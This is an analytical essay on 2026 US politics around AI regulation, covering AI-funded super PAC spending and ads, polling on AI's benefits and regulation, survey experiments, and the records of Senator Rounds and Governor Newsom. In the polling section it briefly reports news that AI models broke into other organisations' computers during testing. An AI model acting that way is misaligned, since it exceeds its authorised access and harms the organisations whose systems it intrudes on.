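The election money came from both sides of the dispute over regulation. Leading the Future received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation (Koltai, 2026). It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First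 Action, received $40 million from Anthropic and passed $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to its Republican one. Anthropic barred at least some of its money from being spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, a report in The Intercept (Sledge, 2026).

The networks were sometimes on the same side. In the Illinois primaries in March, both Think Big and Public First's Democratic arm opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy, according to Fortune (2026). Public First's spending therefore did not always support the strictest available rules.

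Sledge found that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to Sataua, whose count is slightly higher, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

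Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that no AI company had spent heavily on Lasher and that, after winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had kept a prominent opponent out of Congress but had not defeated his agenda, and Public First had lost its most expensive race. A legislator who watched the contest might still conclude that writing an AI safety law attracts millions of dollars in attacks.

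After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Sledge reported five days before the vote that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. In the South Carolina Senate race, two super PACs with links to the network spent $4.8 million over the cycle on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. One of them was Building the Future, which Build American AI had created. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

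Public First also had mixed results. Its Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer in Florida, who lost to a Democrat Think Big had supported. In Colorado, the network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, who lost his seat (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

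None of these results shows clearly what voters think about AI. Democrats did well across the country, so a Republican with AI money could have lost for many other reasons. High success rates are no more informative, because a group can achieve them by choosing favourites. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

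### Advertisements that leave out AI

Bellingcat's Kolina Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates, and found that those from the AI-funded super PACs often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded ads by both Think Big and American Mission. In Utah, Think Big told viewers that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", the movement that supports President Trump. In Texas, American Mission praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

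American Mission spent about $372,000 showing one advertisement for Gober, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Its closest reference to AI was a mention of his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". In Illinois, advertisements from AI-funded groups reminded voters that Democratic candidates had supported the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, according to Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarises news coverage. Those advertisements raised health care without promising AI cures.

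There were exceptions. An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026). In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI openly and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost his Senate seat, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 there, so the result does not show whether the message failed.

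Many Democratic campaigns, by contrast, spoke freely about AI and technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and state governors' races with paid advertising on what it calls tech accountability. Its report *The AI Election* (2026) states that this advertising cost about $60 million by some estimates, and that Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The most common messages linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates also connected AI with insurers' refusals to pay for care, which is nearly the opposite of the industry's medical argument.

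The organisation says its count proves the message is a winning one, because campaigns test advertisements before paying for them. But it has an interest in that conclusion and reached it before the election. The count does show that AI was not too obscure a subject for a 30-second advertisement, which rules out one innocent explanation for the industry's silence.

The Future of Life Institute also named AI directly in an $8 million campaign called "Protect What's Human". *Protect what's human*, by Combs, quotes two of the campaign's advertisements. In one, the narrator asks whether children will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". In the other, the narrator says "our hands built America", and the advertisement ends with a request to regulate AI. The institute is best known for warning about human extinction, but these advertisements are about childhood and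 work. Supporters and opponents of regulation had apparently both decided that the public would respond better to familiar concerns than to their largest claims about the future.

### Why the groups might have kept quiet

Sledge's explanation is that AI had become unpopular and the industry knew it. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The groups' retreat from contested races after June fits this account. If they had thought cures would win over doubtful voters, they could have campaigned on them. The melanoma vaccine had been in the news since August, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October.

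Public First's advertising complicates the explanation that Leading the Future avoided mentioning AI because its position was unpopular. Public First's position, that AI needs stronger safeguards, is popular in polls, so it had little reason to hide the subject. Yet it too paid for advertisements that did not mention AI, including one for a Republican and one for a Democrat in Texas. A group may leave out its main cause because voters dislike it, or because they care more about something else. Comparing how often each network mentioned AI would help to separate these two reasons. If Public First mentioned it far more often, unpopularity would seem the better explanation for why Leading the Future did not.

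Other industries and interest groups also campaign on unrelated subjects. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, with advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reports that a group aligned with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent $9.8 million on two House candidates in Illinois this year under the name Elect Chicago Women. Such groups need their candidates to win and care little about voters' reasons. They also want other politicians to notice who paid. An advertisement about immigration can therefore pressure a legislator over AI without mentioning AI.

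Medical benefits are also hard to use in an election advertisement. Voters have no reason to prefer Gober to his rivals because of a cancer vaccine unless one of those rivals would have blocked it, and as the previous section showed, few of the disputed laws would have done so. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, gave a simpler reason: the debate over AI was still at an early stage and would develop over future elections. That explanation is convenient for a group accused of hiding its purpose, but it could also be true.

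Election advertisements are therefore fairly good evidence that the groups did not think AI's benefits were the best way to elect their candidates, but poor evidence that voters would reject the argument if they heard it. The policy campaigns are more revealing because Build American AI and the Innovation Council had to talk about AI and could choose any benefit. In the advertisements described here, they featured China, jobs and a joke about Father's Day rather than cancer.

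## Whether benefits have moved public opinion

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Fifty-seven per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So far there is little sign that optimism about medical research has weakened the belief that AI needs more regulation. Those who hope that AI's benefits will build support for faster development need that to happen.

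Polls that repeat the same question can show whether opinion has moved, and polls that ask about several uses of AI can show whether people who like medical AI also want faster development. Neither kind of poll can show why opinion moved or whether one opinion caused the other. Experiments can show causes, but they usually test the effect of reading a few paragraphs and measure it minutes later.

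### Trends since 2021

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains one of the longest series on public opinion of AI. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 38 per cent were more concerned. That share rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and has hardly changed since. The share who were more excited fell from 18 per cent in 2021, when the wording was slightly different, to 9 per cent in June 2026.

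Most of the rise in concern came before the AI-designed bacteriophages, Project Glasswing and the late-stage results of the melanoma vaccine. The first two did not bring concern down. Pew's latest survey came two months before the vaccine results, so it could not measure their effect.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports larger shifts in opinion. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Medical successes seem unlikely to have caused the earlier improvement, since it ended just as they became more impressive.

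| Percentage of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More excited than concerned (Pew Research Center) | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs (Gallup) | 75 | 75 | 73 | 79 |

Other survey series show opinion moving in different directions. *Support for AI Development* (2024) tracked opinion daily until 2024 and found falling support for further development. One researcher ran the survey, with 11 new respondents a day. A single day's result means almost nothing, but the responses add up to about 4,000 a year. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of voters worried about AI has fallen over three years, to about four in ten. It also found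 voters almost evenly split on whether AI would be more helpful (42 per cent) or more harmful (39 per cent).

Support for regulation has not fallen. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to 74 per cent in March 2026 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That rise is only just larger than the two polls' combined margin of error. Annenberg's figure rose from 65 to 68 per cent between the spring and summer of 2026, which is within the margin of error.

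None of this proves that benefits had no effect, because other things changed at the same time. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in less than a year. In Gallup's, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent. Opposition to new data centres grew even faster, with the share of Annenberg's respondents who opposed building them in their own area rising from 49 per cent in the spring of 2026 to 61 per cent by the summer. News also emerged that summer that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

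If medical news lowered concern by five points and fears about jobs raised it by five, Pew would have recorded no change. The trends can rule out a large net gain in goodwill towards AI, but not a smaller gain that other news cancelled out.

The data centre figures also show that people can turn against one part of the AI industry without changing their view of AI as a whole. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. People might likewise approve of medical AI without becoming more favourable to AI as a whole.

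Wider personal use has not made Americans much keener on AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025. Yet Pew Research Center found almost the same level of concern in June 2026 as a year earlier. Its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, but more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively.

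### How many people want AI to go faster

In late September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 people. "Too fast" was the answer of 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

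The September AP-NORC poll is hard to compare with Pew's February poll because the two offered different answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 16 per cent chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. If the unsure are included, the share saying "too fast" barely changed, but if they are left out, it fell from 75 per cent in February to 65 per cent in September. The two polls are therefore not a reliable basis for deciding whether the year's events affected opinion.

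In all of these polls, few people want AI to move faster. Pew found that 2 per cent thought AI was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 2 per cent in early May and 1 per cent a few weeks later. A Fox News poll of registered voters found 6 per cent, though it asked about the use of AI and not its development. The highest figure was AP-NORC's 8 per cent.

Opponents of a pause can still draw some support from these polls. The 27 per cent who called the pace of AI "about right" in the AP-NORC poll may well not want the government to slow it, and people who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a particular law. In the Fox News poll, 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the AP-NORC poll 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it.

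AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). People rated each aim separately, so they could support all of them. At least three in ten must have rated both human control and innovation highly, and their answers don't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

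### Medical research and health care

Medical research is unusually popular among the uses of AI. In its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked people what effect they expected AI to have on thirteen areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm, by 41 percentage points. The next best was the effectiveness of government services, where pessimists outnumbered optimists by seven points. They led by 46 points on jobs and 63 on privacy.

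Industry campaigns focused more on competition with China than on cures, but only 5 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on that competition, while 43 per cent expected a negative one. The question is ambiguous, since someone might answer "negative" because AI could make the rivalry more dangerous, not because they expect America to lose. Still, the answers give little reason to think that most voters see a lead over China as one of AI's benefits.

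Military uses divide people more evenly. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 51 per cent opposed letting the armed forces use AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it, while 45 per cent supported using AI for military surveillance for security purposes and 44 per cent opposed it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes earlier research in which people who knew more about AI were more willing to accept AI surgery and self-driving vehicles, but not autonomous weapons. The strongest defensive case for better models is finding and repairing software flaws. These questions are a poor guide to opinion on that use, because someone could oppose AI targeting and still be glad that a hospital uses AI to keep hackers out.

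Small changes in wording greatly affect poll results, even within medicine. In April 2025 Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances", and 59 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, while 24 per cent thought the opposite. In March 2026 it asked about "health care" instead, and 43 per cent expected more good and 45 per cent more harm. The change in wording probably explains much of the difference, because Annenberg's respondents were still strongly positive about "medical research and discoveries" that same month. However, Annenberg also let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, which may have led some doubters to choose that option instead of "negative".

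"Health care" covers things that "medical advances" does not, such as insurance, so a person can welcome a new cancer drug and still dread the use of AI to deny coverage for it. In 2025, 71 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims.

Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human. This roughly fits the view that people want medical AI with safeguards, but the question did not mention any drawback to adding a doctor, such as the longer wait it might mean in practice.

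None of these polls includes a question that makes people choose directly between earlier cures and safer AI, and the answers would depend heavily on the wording. For example, a law might require two months of safety tests before a company may release a new frontier model. One pollster could ask whether the government should slow down AI "even if this delays cures for cancer". Another could ask whether companies should be allowed to skip safety tests to reach the market sooner. Each could probably get a majority for the answer they wanted, even though both were asking about the same law. To ask fairly, a pollster would have to give the length of the delay, say how likely it is to affect patients, and describe the risk the tests are meant to reduce.

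Questions about who should regulate AI have a similar weakness. Annenberg found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent wanted the states to. Supporters of pre-emption could quote this result, but the question did not mention blocking state laws, let alone doing so before Congress had written replacements.

### People who expect cures and want rules

Annenberg's spring survey makes it possible to compare hopes for medicine with views on regulation, group by group.

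| Group | Expects AI to help medical research | Says there is too little regulation |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 65% |
| Democrats | 57% | 77% |
| Republicans | 57% | 53% |
| Aged 18–29 | 43% | 70% |
| Aged 65 and over | 63% | 73% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 31% | 67% |
| Used AI a few times at most | 52% | 70% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 72% | 60% |

Democrats and Republicans are equally hopeful about medical research but 24 points apart on regulation, so hopes for medicine cannot explain the gap between the parties. Older people are much more hopeful than young people but about equally likely to want more regulation. The best evidence for a link between hopes for medicine and views on regulation is that heavy users of AI are more hopeful than non-users and less likely to want more regulation. But the difference is 41 points on medicine and seven on regulation,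 and because the survey included 195 non-users, the seven-point difference could be due to chance. Even among heavy users, a clear majority want more regulation.

At least 22 per cent of all adults must hold both opinions, because 57 and 65 per cent add up to 122. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 37 per cent would hold both. Annenberg's published tables do not show how many people gave both answers, so they cannot establish whether people who expect cures are more likely to object to rules. The comparison between groups suggests that any such tendency is weak.

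Trust in AI companies may matter more to public opinion than hopes for medicine. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing AI down or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted the government were more likely to support these measures. If a famous cure made people trust the companies, as Amodei hopes, it might reduce support for restrictions. But the survey measured trust and policy views at the same time, and some people may trust AI companies because they already dislike regulation, in which case a cure would change little.

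Most Americans seem to accept that the companies care about medicine. In May 2026, 71 per cent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for scientific and medical advances. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that most people think the promise to cure cancer is deceptive, though people can believe that a company is trying and still think it exaggerates. In the same poll, 78 per cent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78 per cent said they wanted to replace human workers. At least 49 per cent must therefore have believed that the companies were seeking both medical progress and more power for themselves. These people do not need convincing that AI could help patients, but they do need some reason to think that this is worth giving the companies more freedom.

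### What information about harm does

There is good experimental evidence that bad news about AI increases support for stopping it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment that randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups of about 500. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for example with faked videos. Another read about AI in routine campaign work, a third read about AI in voter outreach, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being".

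Thirty-eight per cent of those who had read about deception agreed, compared with 29 per cent of the control group. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 15 percentage points. In a further experiment with 4,451 people, reading about deception also made Democrats more likely to support a halt, whichever party was responsible for the deception. It did not make people think less of that party, so people blamed AI for what the campaigners had done with it.

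This is surprising, because a halt to powerful AI would be a very indirect way to stop faked campaign videos, which existing models can make. People evidently generalised from one bad use to AI as a whole. The prediction that benefits will build support for faster development assumes that people will generalise in the same way from a good use, such as one in hospitals. The experiment makes that more plausible, but bad news may change people's overall view of AI more easily than good news does.

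The results from the two groups that read about AI in ordinary campaign work can't settle whether benefits move public opinion. Automatic transcription may help a campaign manager, but few voters would see it as a benefit to themselves. In a separate survey for the same study, most of these uses also worried at least half of the respondents.

Other harms can have similar effects. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, an experiment with 993 people, some respondents read that unrestricted AI tools could erode mathematical skills. Their beliefs changed considerably, by 0.43 standard deviations, and their support for collective restrictions rose, but their own demand for AI tools barely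 changed.

The respondents still wanted the tools for themselves, even as they came to favor limits for everyone more strongly. This counts against the expectation that useful products will turn people against rules. A patient could likewise insist that an AI system check her scan and still vote for a candidate who wants to regulate its maker.

### Experiments that include benefits

No published experiment appears to have shown people a medical benefit of AI and then reported the effect on their support for a pause or for safety rules. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest. It reports three studies with 10,800 participants in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI destroying humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about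 AI's positive capabilities. A control group read no headlines.

The second study, with 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States, also measured support for AI governance. But Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does. The main text does not give the effect of the positive headlines on support for governance, but the data are public, so another researcher could probably calculate it quickly.

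One of their results suggests the effect might be small. Participants rated AI's benefits as more likely than its existential risks, so evidently many of them already believed in the benefits. Telling people what they already think is less likely to change their minds than telling them about a danger they had not considered. But reading about a patient AI has saved might still affect people who only vaguely believe that AI will help medicine.

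*Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese experiment, has a similar gap. It presented internet users with different scenarios of harm from generative AI. Scenarios in which individuals lost jobs, money or private data reduced acceptance the most. People who found the technology useful accepted it more readily, but the scenarios varied the risks, not the benefits. The experiment also measured acceptance of the technology, and people can accept it while wanting strict rules for it.

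The most direct test of whether people prefer safety or innovation in AI regulation is a conjoint experiment, in which they choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each affected people's choices.

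Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that aimed at innovation. One proposal in every pair had to win, so safety proposals won about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44. The gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China.

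The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before choosing, people read a balanced account of the risks and benefits in each area, including the possibility of stronger defences. They still preferred safety, by about the same margin in all three areas. Because everyone read about both risks and benefits, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of reading about the benefits.

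It also leaves out medicine, where supporters of acceleration would expect to do best. "Innovation" is an abstract word, and a proposal to bring cancer drugs to patients two years sooner might well have been more popular than one that promised safety. People rated the innovation proposals above the midpoint of the scale on average, so most did not find them unacceptable. People with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others. Most legislators belong to that group, so they may be easier to persuade than their voters.

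### An experiment that would settle more

The survey experiment outlined earlier would be more informative with four groups. One would read the neutral text, one the account of the melanoma vaccine, one an account of the summer's break-ins by AI models, and one both accounts, because voters hear good and bad news together. All participants would then answer the question about stopping AI that Jungherr and colleagues used, so that the effect of the vaccine account could be compared with the nine-point effect in that study. Participants would also say whether they supported compulsory tests for frontier models and whether they supported the use of AI in hospitals.

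If reading about the vaccine made people more favorable to AI in hospitals but did not change their other answers, their approval of medical AI would not be spreading to AI in general. The researchers could also tell only half of those who read about the vaccine that no frontier model designed it. If support for faster development rose only among those who were not told, it would rest on a mistaken belief about how the vaccine was designed, and opponents could undo the effect by correcting that belief.

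The sample would have to be large. By the same statistical standards as in the osteoporosis example, the number of people needed on each side of a comparison is roughly

*n* = 15.7 · *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the share who would support a halt anyway and *d* is the size of the change. With *p* at 29 per cent, a nine-point effect needs about 400 people on each side and a three-point effect about 3,600. Everyone who read about the vaccine could count on one side and everyone who did not on the other, so 7,200 people in all would be enough to detect a three-point effect. Testing whether good news weakens the effect of bad news by three points would take about four times as many. A small study that found no effect would therefore prove very little.

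Researchers should also ask the same people again a month later, because an effect that has disappeared by then would hardly matter in an election. They could run a second version about defence, using an account of Project Glasswing instead of the vaccine.

Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026. If regulators approve the melanoma vaccine, a similar survey could also compare people's views before and after the approval, and ask whether they had heard about it. People who follow medical news will differ in other ways from those who don't, so the result would be less certain than an experiment's. But it would measure the response to an actual treatment rather than to a written description of one.

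## Whether benefits have moved lawmakers and governments

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, lost his wife to cancer in 2021. He has since become one of the Senate's most active members on AI and has predicted that the technology could soon cure most cancers. His record is a good place to look for signs that medical benefits have persuaded an American lawmaker to oppose AI rules.

### Rounds on cancer and regulation

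In 2023 Rounds told Axios about a new treatment his wife, Jean, had received. By the summer of 2021 she had tumours in her brain, and he thought she was close to death. Doctors then gave her a form of radiation that had not existed two years earlier. Within about a month the tumours had gone and she could write again, and the couple had another four months together. Like Amodei's story about his father, this shows why a two-year delay can matter so much to a patient, though Rounds did not say that AI had anything to do with the treatment.

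On 19 October 2023, Senator Mike Rounds and three other senators held a panel on AI in cancer research. According to his office's *Rounds, Working Group to Host Discussion on AI in Cancer Research*, the speakers included a former director of the National Cancer Institute and Google's chief clinical officer. Rounds said in his opening remarks that new regulation should be "speeding up AI innovation in this space, not slowing it down" (Dakota War College's *Rounds Hosts Discussion on AI in Cancer Research*). He was talking about rules for AI in health care and did not mention rules for frontier models.

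In an August 2024 handout for South Dakota legislators, he included the heading "AI can help cure cancer" and, on the same page, praised a "light touch" on regulation. But he justified the light touch by saying that it would encourage companies to innovate in the United States, and cancer was only one of the attractions he listed, with national security first and the national debt third.

Senator Mike Rounds made his boldest prediction in March 2025, when he said, "Over the next five years, we can cure the vast majority of cancers," according to Washington AI Network's *Sen. Mike Rounds Predicts AI Could Cure Cancer in Five Years*. Given how long trials take, most of those cures would have had to be in human testing when he spoke.

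That June, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Rounds argued that AI's long-term development required "a consistent policy throughout the United States", but sympathised with states that were tired of waiting for Congress (Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025)). A week later he voted with nearly the whole Senate to remove the moratorium. South Dakota's attorney general thanked him for letting the state enforce its laws on deepfake child pornography and elections (South Dakota Attorney General's *Attorney General Jackley Praises U.S. Senate For Striking State Prohibition* (2025)).

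Rounds now tends to argue for speed by talking about China. In October 2025 he told a Republican audience that American destroyers in the Red Sea had less than 12 seconds to respond to an attack, and that the planned Golden Dome missile shield would need AI. "We cannot lose this race," he said, according to The Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025). Missile defence is a real defensive use of AI, and a few seconds matter more there than in medicine. But it needs fast, reliable systems for spotting and tracking missiles, which are not obviously the same as stronger general-purpose models.

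Cures feature more in Rounds's bills on research. In July 2026 he and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, proposed the Homestake AI Act, under which the Energy Department would collect and sequence the genomes of organisms from unusual or threatened places. Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026) lists OpenAI and Microsoft among the bill's supporters. The bill would pay for data, which many cancer researchers say they lack. Its published summary includes no provision that would loosen rules on AI developers.

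Rounds, a Republican who has also proposed letting banks test AI products under looser supervision, might well have favoured light regulation anyway. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, shares his wish for faster progress against cancer, and in 2024 joined him in proposing more research on brain tumours. That wish has not led Blumenthal to want fewer rules for frontier models, and he has joined Josh Hawley, a Republican, in proposing a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

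One constituent doubts that Rounds has put cancer first. In The South Dakota Standard's *2026 letter to Sen. Rounds* (2026), the retired journalist Misti Snow accuses him of supporting the Trump administration's cuts to medical research. She calls the roughly $10 million he obtained for cancer equipment in South Dakota "a pittance" beside cuts of more than $2 billion at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Snow is an open critic and does not cite a particular vote. Still, a senator's votes on research budgets would be more direct evidence of his concern for patients than his views on AI law.

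### Comparing the decisions

Politicians can mention cures without being influenced by the prospect of them. The evidence of influence is better when the same person decides a similar question twice, or when people who agree about the benefits vote differently. The kind of decision also matters, because a government can spend more on medical AI, or speak more optimistically about it, without changing any rule that binds developers.

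| Decision | What it changed | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Nothing binding; recommended more spending | Science, medicine, the economy and security, with some attention to risks |
| Newsom's veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Stopped a binding law | The bill judged models by their size and cost |
| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | Left states free to pass binding laws | Children, musicians, jobs and states' rights |
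| Newsom's signing of SB 53, September 2025 | Created a binding law | Public safety alongside a growing industry |
| Trump's order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Set federal agencies against state laws | National security, the economy and "dominance" |
| Federal AI-for-science programmes, 2025–26 | Provided or proposed money, computers and data | Cures, energy and defence |

### The Senate forums and the roadmap

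Rounds and Heinrich belonged to a group of four senators, led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer, that held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts in late 2023. None of the forums was devoted to medicine, and the cancer panel was a separate event.

At the first forum, on 13 September, Bill Gates said AI could help address world hunger and Elon Musk warned that it could threaten civilisation. When Schumer asked whether the government needed to regulate AI, every executive present raised a hand, as Lazzaro reported in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (2023). Soon afterwards, other industry figures warned that rules would stifle innovation. Senator Ted Cruz said such rules might let China out-innovate the United States, and Senator Roger Marshall compared leadership in AI to leadership in weapons and satellites. In the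 remarks Lazzaro quotes, neither senator based his case on hunger or disease.

Medicine had a stronger advocate at the second forum, on innovation. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, released by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists statements from Sean McClain, who founded the drug-design company AbSci, and Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute and a leading supporter of a pause, also attended.

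The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They began with AI's capacity to "revolutionize the realms of science, medicine, agriculture, and beyond", and mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" a few lines later. They urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, more than four times the 2025 budget of the National Cancer Institute. Schumer said a similar amount could go to defence, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

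The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, not from an estimate of what patients needed. The money would have supported many fields, including biotechnology, robotics, computer chips and new materials. Medicine was one of many reasons the senators gave for spending public money on AI.

The senators were much vaguer about binding rules. They encouraged companies to test their models and withhold any that failed to meet industry standards, but left Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. According to Axios (2024), a coalition that included the AI Now Institute complained that the senators had committed taxpayers' money to "innovation" without explaining how it would help or protect people.

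The promise of cures may have contributed to this imbalance, but there are simpler explanations. Two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on every line, and senators usually find it easier to agree on spending than on restrictions. They also depended on the committees that would write any law. On health care, they asked for laws that would support wider use of AI and also include "appropriate guardrails and safety measures to protect patients".

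### Newsom's two decisions

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, on 29 September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He mentioned the benefits of AI only in general terms, such as "the promise of this technology to advance the public good", and did not refer to medicine.

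His main objection is awkward for people who want to regulate frontier models and leave narrow AI alone, because a genome model that designs viruses is the kind of small, specialised system he described. Taken literally, his reasoning could have led to rules on medical research tools that SB 1047 would not have covered.

Newsom may have vetoed the bill for reasons he did not state. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill had set off "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry", according to Brice in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). The companies' importance to the state's economy could explain the veto even if the prospect of future cures played no part.

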